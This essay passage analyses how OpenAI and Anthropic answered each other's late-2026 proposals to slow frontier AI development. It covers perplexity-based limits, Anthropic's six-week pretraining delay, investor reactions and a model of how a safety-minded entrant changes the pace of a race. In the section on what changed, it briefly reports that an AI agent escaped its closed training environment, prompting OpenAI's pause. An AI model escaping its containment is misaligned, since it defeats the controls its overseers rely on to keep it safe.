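OpenAI's leaders had said similar things before the essay, so these replies don't clearly show that Anthropic's example worked. Six days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution," and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that he expected labs to slow down voluntarily. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from the day before the essay that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading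 labs. The summer's incidents had alarmed both companies, and may explain their agreement better than either one's influence on the other.

In late November, Pachocki proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss, or perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text before it learns to answer questions or use tools. Labs could adopt common limits based partly on this score and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He also published OpenAI's own figures, admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

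On November 30, Amodei published his second essay, which proposed a law to pace AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that OpenAI's next statement came only hours later, so OpenAI had probably drafted it before reading his essay. In that statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

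Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures too. He called this "responding in kind," and it is the clearest case in the exchange of one lab matching another's sacrifice. However, he doubted that loss would make a good limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, labs could game it, and limiting it would push them toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't measure. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, finds that capabilities among open reasoning models with the same perplexity have risen about 52 percent as fast as at the open frontier overall. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

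### What changed besides words

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost." The pause had begun by September 11, so it can't have been a response to Amodei's essay.

Anthropic's largest step was to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is more than a third of the time a lab has typically held the top score on Epoch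 AI's index. But in Gan's model, falling six weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals would lower a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to 31 percent.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Investors did not seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent that morning. Investors may have expected rivals to slow down too, expected regulation that favored the company, or thought the delay too small to matter.

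Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. The law Amodei proposes would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is thus about a fifth as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Amodei describes the shorter period as an experimental first step, so competition may not explain the entire gap.

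Product releases show no sign of a retreat. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models ten days after Amodei's first essay. But a delay in pretraining takes months to reach customers, so the winter's pauses would not affect releases until 2027. Spending on computing was still growing severalfold a year at both companies. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures, including how it divides its computing power, to shift if labs coordinated on pacing, but it does not promise to shift them alone.

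By early December, each company had slowed some of its training and given its own reason, and neither had publicly cut its research in response to a cut by the other.

### What would rivals have done without a safety-minded lab?

Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, and the answer depends partly on what Anthropic's founders would have done instead. The vaccine race can show how much this matters. Suppose firms 1 and 2 care only about profit, all firms pay for research as they go, and the loser gets nothing.

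| | Effort of firm 1 | Effort of firm 2 | Effort of firm 3 | Average wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody founds a third firm** | 0.682 | 0.682 | – | 8.8 |
| **The founders stay at firm 1 and halve its research costs** | 1.164 | 0.761 | – | 6.2 |
| **They found a firm with harm concern (speed costs it twice as much)** | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.439 | 6.1 |
| **Somebody founds an ordinary third firm** | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 5.0 |
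| **They found a firm with winner concern (losing costs it 0.5)** | 0.828 | 0.828 | 1.119 | 4.3 |

Critics of safety-minded labs tend to compare the third row with the first. The cautious firm works more slowly than anyone else, but the new competition makes firms 1 and 2 speed up, and the vaccine arrives almost three months sooner. Defenders compare the third row with the fourth. If an ordinary firm would otherwise have been the third competitor, the cautious firm's presence makes its rivals work more slowly. If the founders would otherwise have stayed at their old employer and made it more efficient, founding the new firm hardly changes the speed of the race, though it changes who is likely to win. These figures come from one form of the race. If firms paid for their research in advance, a third competitor would make each of the others work less.

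The last row is the worst case for a founder who fears haste. A lab that starts out with harm concern can acquire winner concern as it comes to distrust its competitors, without changing its mission statement.

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google rushed out its own chatbot within months, so the commercial race did not need a product from Anthropic to begin. But rivals did not know about Anthropic's restraint when they made their plans, so the episode can't show how they would have responded to a public promise to hold back.

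The six-week delay is public, and it directly affects one lab. If evaluators inside OpenAI or Google could compare the companies' training schedules from before November 30 with what they did afterward, they could see whether either company slowed down or used the time to catch up. They would have to allow for other news, such as the progress of the proposed laws. Even a clear result would only measure the response to six weeks of restraint by a lab that its rivals already expected to compete with.
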